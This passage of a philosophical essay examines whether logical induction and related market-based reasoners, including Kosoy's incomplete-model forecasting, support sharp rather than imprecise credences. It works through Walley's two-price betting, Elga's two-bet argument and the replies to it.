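1. We can model a reasoner with limited computing power as a market.
2. A market can post one price for each sentence without any polynomial-time trader exploiting it.
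3. So a reasoner with limited computing power can have sharp credences.
4. So a rational reasoner will have sharp credences.

The existence theorem supports the claim that such a reasoner can have sharp credences, but only in a weak sense of "can". It shows that some program could post these prices given enough time, but not that a person could. Although the traders have to run in polynomial time, LIA itself needs far more.

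The last step infers that credences should be sharp from the fact that they can be. A driver can obey a 60 mph limit by driving at exactly 47 mph, but it doesn't follow that obeying the limit requires driving at 47. The argument needs another premise, for example that reasoners with imprecise credences always do worse, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

The theorem weakens the complaint that sharp credences demand too much of a finite reasoner, but this isn't the main complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), both sides accept that precise credences are an idealisation. Defenders of precision think we fall short of it only because we lack computing power and insight into our own minds. Their opponents think that even a reasoner without these limits might lack precise credences, because the evidence may not support any particular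 number.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives an example of such evidence before arguing against imprecision. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. A faster computer wouldn't help you choose between 18%, 54% and 91%, and it wouldn't help with CH either.

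### A market with two prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as having one price per sentence, so their theorem could only produce sharp credences. Bruno de Finetti made a similar assumption in his betting argument for the laws of probability, namely that if you won't buy a bet at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). C. A. B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley developed a detailed theory without it in 1991.

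In Walley's theory, the most you would pay for a bet is its *lower prevision*, and the least you would sell it for is its *upper prevision*. For example, you might pay up to 10 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the next object is toothpaste, and sell one for 80 cents or more. Between those prices, you would do neither. The two prices correspond to an imprecise credence. Your buying prices are coherent if and only if there is a set of probability distributions for which each price is the bet's lowest expected value. Different sets can give the same prices, so the prices may not capture everything about the belief.

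Suppose the reasoner in logical induction posts a selling price, which traders pay when they buy, and a buying price, which they receive when they sell. We can keep the same definition of exploitation.

A reasoner could post a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1 for every sentence. A trader would then have to pay a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar, or sell a share for nothing, so it could never make a profit, even with unlimited computing power. But these prices contain no information, even about whether 1 + 1 = 2.

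Walley's conditions rule out this extreme case, because they require you to accept any bet that is certain to make money. Once the deductive process has proved "1 + 1 = 2", you must be willing to pay any price below a dollar for it. But a reasoner can meet this requirement by doing very little:

- If a sentence is true in every plausible world, both its prices are 1.
- If a sentence is false in every plausible world, both its prices are 0.
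- Otherwise, the buying price is 0 and the selling price is 1.

These prices are coherent in Walley's sense on every day, if we count only the plausible worlds as possible. No trader can profit from them, but they reflect only what has been proved so far, so the reasoner has no opinion about a remote digit of π until someone calculates it.

### Where the convergence proof fails

With a single price, a trader can profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. A gap between the two prices reduces this profit. Suppose the midpoint between the reasoner's prices keeps moving from 40 to 60 cents and back:

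| Gap between the prices | Trader pays on a low day | Trader receives on a high day | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| 10 cents | 45 cents | 55 cents | 10 cents |
| 20 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 |
| 30 cents | 55 cents | 45 cents | −10 cents |

The proof breaks down where it puts a lower limit on the trader's cash. The limit for a single price is (ε/2) × V − p × H, where the trader has traded V shares, holds H, and trades only at prices at least ε/2 away from p. With a gap of g centred on the midpoint, the trader pays up to g/2 more for each share it buys and receives up to g/2 less for each share it sells. The limit becomes

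((ε − g)/2) × V − p × H.

If g is at least ε, the first term no longer grows as the trader keeps trading, so endless swings don't guarantee unlimited profit. A trader who waits for the most extreme prices can still profit when the gap is somewhat larger, but once the gap is as wide as the whole swing, no trader can profit from the swing alone.

Part of the convergence result still holds when the buying and selling prices differ. If the market's selling price keeps falling below 45 cents and its buying price keeps rising above 55, a trader can still exploit it by buying below 45 and selling above 55. So if no trader exploits the market, there must be at least one number that, from some day on, the range between the two prices always contains or comes very close to containing. If the gap also shrinks to zero, both prices converge to that number. Ordinary convergence is the special case in which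 the gap is zero from the start.

### Does learning require a single price?

A defender of sharp credences can reply that the market learns because it has to trade at a single price. If the digits of π are unpredictable, traders can profit from any single price for "this digit of π is a 7" that stays away from 10 cents. But a reasoner who buys at 5 cents and sells at 30 can keep those prices forever. Similarly, traders can force the reasoner's selling price for a theorem up to a dollar, but they can't force the reasoner to offer anything for it.

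This is a good reason to want a reasoner to commit itself, but a small gap between buying and selling prices would do nearly as well. Suppose we post a buying price one cent below LIA's price and a selling price one cent above it, keeping both between 0 and 1. If a trader exploited this market, it could also exploit LIA, because placing the same orders at LIA's own prices would do at least as well in every world. No polynomial-time trader can exploit LIA, so none can exploit the two-price market either, and the prices for an unpredictable digit still approach 9 and 11 cents.

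The existence theorem therefore shows that imprecise credences are available too. If availability were enough to make sharp credences required, imprecise credences would also be required, and no one can have both.

People may also leave a gap between their buying and selling prices because the other side may know more. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* describes this gap as a measure of "adversariality". A logical inductor can tolerate losing to better-informed traders because their total winnings are bounded, however high the bound is. A person with modest savings would do better to refuse some of these bets. But this may only be caution about betting, since you could have a sharp credence of 0.10 in a claim about a digit and still refuse to bet on it against someone who has just calculated the digit.

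### Elga's two bets

Elga tries to show that imprecise credences are irrational even when nobody is better informed. You care only about money, and you learn in advance that you will be offered two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

If you accept both, you know you will gain $5 whatever happens, so Elga argues that rejecting both is irrational. You don't have to accept both, since someone who is nearly certain of H would do better to accept only Bet B.

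If you have a sharp credence in H, at least one bet is always favourable, because Bet A is favourable below 0.6 and Bet B is favourable above 0.4. Suppose instead that your credence is the interval from 0.10 to 0.80. Bet A is favourable at some values in the interval but not at others, so it seems that you may either accept or reject it. The same is true of Bet B, so it seems that you may reject both, which Elga calls absurd.

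Bet A is the same as selling 25 shares of H at 60 cents each, and Bet B is the same as buying 25 shares at 40 cents each. A reasoner who buys only at 10 cents or less and sells only at 80 cents or more will refuse both. If the reasoner had accepted both, the shares would have cancelled out, leaving $5 in cash. The example works even for CH, since the $5 doesn't depend on anyone ever settling it.

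The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out this reasoner, because it penalises losing money to traders but not missing a certain gain. Elga's principle, that you must not turn down the $5, could therefore supply the missing step in the argument for sharpness. But the argument would then rest entirely on that principle, because Elga's reasoning is about perfectly rational agents and doesn't depend on any market or on whether a computer can calculate sharp credences.

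Elga also considers rules that might let someone with imprecise credences avoid the problem:

- **Use the midpoint.** With an interval from 0.10 to 0.80, you would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga replies that if your evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it is also too vague to support an exact price.
- **Narrow the interval when you act.** Rejecting Bet A would narrow your credence to the range from 0.60 to 0.80, so you would then accept Bet B. But this means changing your mind about H without any new evidence. In Elga's example, someone who is unsure about the weather would become confident of rain just by choosing to wear a poncho.
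- **Make a plan, or judge the whole sequence.** When you reject Bet A, you could plan to accept Bet B. Or you could say that each rejection is reasonable but the pair isn't. Elga compares someone who has rejected Bet A with someone who was never offered it. Bet B has the same consequences for both of them, so it is hard to see why only one of them may refuse it.

### Replies on behalf of imprecision

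Several philosophers have defended imprecise credences against this argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value.

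On Elga's example, this rule does better than it might seem. With a credence from 0.10 to 0.80, Bet A alone has a minimum expected value of −$5 and Bet B alone has one of −$7.50. If you looked at each bet separately, you would reject both. But you know that both bets are coming, so you can work backwards from the second choice:

| First choice | Minimum value if you then accept Bet B | Minimum value if you then reject Bet B |
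|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Reject Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

If you accept Bet A, you will accept Bet B too and gain $5. If you reject Bet A, you will also reject Bet B and gain nothing, so you should accept both. The rule also treats Elga's two people alike, since someone who has rejected Bet A and someone who was never offered it will both reject Bet B.

Elga could object that this rule is as strict as using the midpoint, because it gives exact buying and selling prices. That seems right, but the two prices still differ, and a sharp credence can't represent that difference. At least for this pair of bets, you can have imprecise credences without giving up the $5.

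Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that we can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. On one version of this idea, it is vague which number between 0.10 and 0.80 is your credence. At least one of the bets is favourable whichever number we choose, so it could be definitely true that you should accept one of them, even if it is vague which one.

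None of these replies shows that imprecise credences are ever *better* than sharp ones. One argument that they are comes from Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the probability of blue is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, a dislike of unknown odds could explain both choices.

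This evidence is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments found these preferences less common than people usually suppose. It also describes a proposal by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people treat the bets as if someone might have rigged the odds.

But logical induction produces a similar contrast. Suppose the price of CH has settled at 0.40. The price of "this unpredictable digit of π is a 0, 1, 2 or 3" will also be about 0.40. Every logical inductor has to learn that price for the digit, whereas the price of CH is partly arbitrary. Sharp credences of 0.40 don't reflect this difference, but an imprecise reasoner could reflect it by having a credence of about 0.40 for the digit and a wide interval for CH.

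A defender of sharp credences can reply that a sharp reasoner's conditional prices can show how firmly the evidence supports a number. A new axiom might move the price of the continuum hypothesis (CH) a long way, while learning thousands of other digits of π would not move the price of a claim about one particular digit. But the conditional prices for CH may also depend on arbitrary choices.

### All the logical inductors as one imprecise belief

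The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imprecise credence as a *credal committee*, with each probability distribution representing one member's opinion. If we treat all the logical inductors over a theory as a committee, their limiting prices are the same for theorems but spread over the whole range between 0 and 1 for an undecidable sentence. Together, these prices seem to describe what the theory implies better than any one member's price does.

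One reply is that the members' disagreement doesn't make any of them imprecise. Elga points out that sharpness doesn't require everyone with the same evidence to have the same credence. Two Bayesians with different priors may both be rational, and the same could be true of two logical inductors.

The other reply is that you have to choose in order to act. If someone offers you a share of CH for 50 cents, you must either buy it or not. But having to choose doesn't show that you have a sharp credence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being *indifferent* between two options from being *undecided*. If you are indifferent between buying the share and keeping your 50 cents, reducing the price by a cent should be enough to make you buy. If you are undecided, it may make no difference, though you still have to either buy or not.

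The committee has a more serious practical problem. The criterion allows any prices on finitely many days, so on day 1,000 the committee's opinions about "1 + 1 = 2" range from 0 to 1. Its members agree only in the limit, so a reasoner who adopted the whole committee's opinions would not know anything on any given day.

We also can't always resolve the committee's disagreements by averaging its members' credences, because the average of two logical inductors may be exploitable. Imprecise credences are usually represented by convex sets, which contain every average of their members, so the committee isn't the usual kind of set. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes how a convex set can arise if we restrict the kinds of trader and fix how much weight each one gets, but the set then depends on those weights.

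### A committee of two

A reasoner with a much smaller committee avoids the problem of knowing nothing on any actual day. The committee consists of two copies of a logical inductor P, adjusted by the reweighting method so that the odds on a sentence F are multiplied by 9 in one copy and divided by 9 in the other. On each day, the reasoner's buying price for every sentence is the lower of the two copies' prices, and its selling price is the higher.

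No polynomial-time trader can exploit this reasoner. A trader always pays at least as much for a share as either copy charges, and receives no more than either copy would pay. A trader that could exploit the reasoner could therefore exploit both copies, which is impossible because each copy is a logical inductor.

Suppose F is undecidable and P's price for it settles at 0.50. The reasoner's prices behave as follows:

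| Sentence | Buying price tends to | Selling price tends to |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | $1 | $1 |
| "The nth digit of π is a 7", on day n, if the digits are unpredictable | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| F | 10 cents | 90 cents |

We don't need to know in advance that F is undecidable. If the theory proves F, both prices go to a dollar. The reasoner learns about provable sentences as well as its two members do, while remaining imprecise about F if F is undecidable. This answers the claim that only a single price can make a market learn, although the reasoner learns by running two sharp markets.

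Replacing the reasoner's single credence in F with a range doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the ends of the range are just as arbitrary. If we had multiplied and divided the odds by 99 instead of 9, the range for F would be 1 to 99 cents. We also have to choose which sentences to reweight, because an undecidable sentence that is independent of F would still have a single price.

### Kosoy's incomplete models

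Market methods can also work directly with sets of probabilities. In *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, Kosoy (2017) points out that the principles behind logical induction apply to much more than logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses them to predict an endless series of observations.

Bayesian forecasting works well if one of the forecaster's hypotheses describes the whole process that generates the observations. But the world is usually more complicated than any hypothesis we can write down. Kosoy therefore uses *incomplete models*, which may describe only some features of the process. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Kosoy describes it as a hybrid of ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, which we can't quantify.

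For example, suppose the observations are 0s and 1s that come in pairs, and the second digit in each pair always repeats the first. A model can include this rule while leaving the first digit completely open. In another of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a noisy sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

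Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. Convergence here means that the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution that the model allows, given the observations so far, tends to 0. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the process in response to the forecasts, provided that the process still satisfies the model.

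The proof uses a market in which gamblers bet against the forecaster. If a forecast lies outside an incomplete model, some bet is fair according to the forecast but has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the model. In the noisy sensor example, if the forecast gives 0 a probability of 0.05, a gambler can spend 5 cents on a bet that pays a dollar on 0. If the model is correct, that bet is worth at least 10 cents on average. The gambler can repeat this whenever the forecast is too low, waiting until earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones.

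As in LIA, a fixed point theorem guarantees a forecast from which the gamblers' combined bets can't profit. Each gambler whose losses are bounded can then win only a bounded amount, so the forecasts must approach the model. Unlike the existence theorem for logical inductors, Kosoy's result doesn't include an algorithm, and the paper leaves computational complexity aside.

Kosoy uses a weaker measure of how close a forecast is to a model than the corresponding Bayesian theorem does. The measure also depends on how much weight we give to observations further in the future. Kosoy suggests thinking of this weighting as a choice of how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable.

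MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the result, says it shows that the methods of logical induction are useful for prediction problems that have nothing to do with logic. The result is also relevant to whether credences should be sharp, because Kosoy's hypotheses are imprecise but the forecast is always a single probability distribution. A reasoner can therefore learn from imprecise hypotheses without having imprecise credences.

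But the theorem guarantees only that the forecast approaches the set. If the noisy sensor's model is the only one on the list, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 for the value 0 may both be acceptable, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. A defender of imprecision could say that the set is all the forecaster has learned, and that it chose an exact number within the set only because it had to post one.

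More observations can narrow the choice if the list contains a more detailed model that the process also satisfies. In Kosoy's setting, every observation eventually arrives and settles the bets on it, but bets on CH are never settled.
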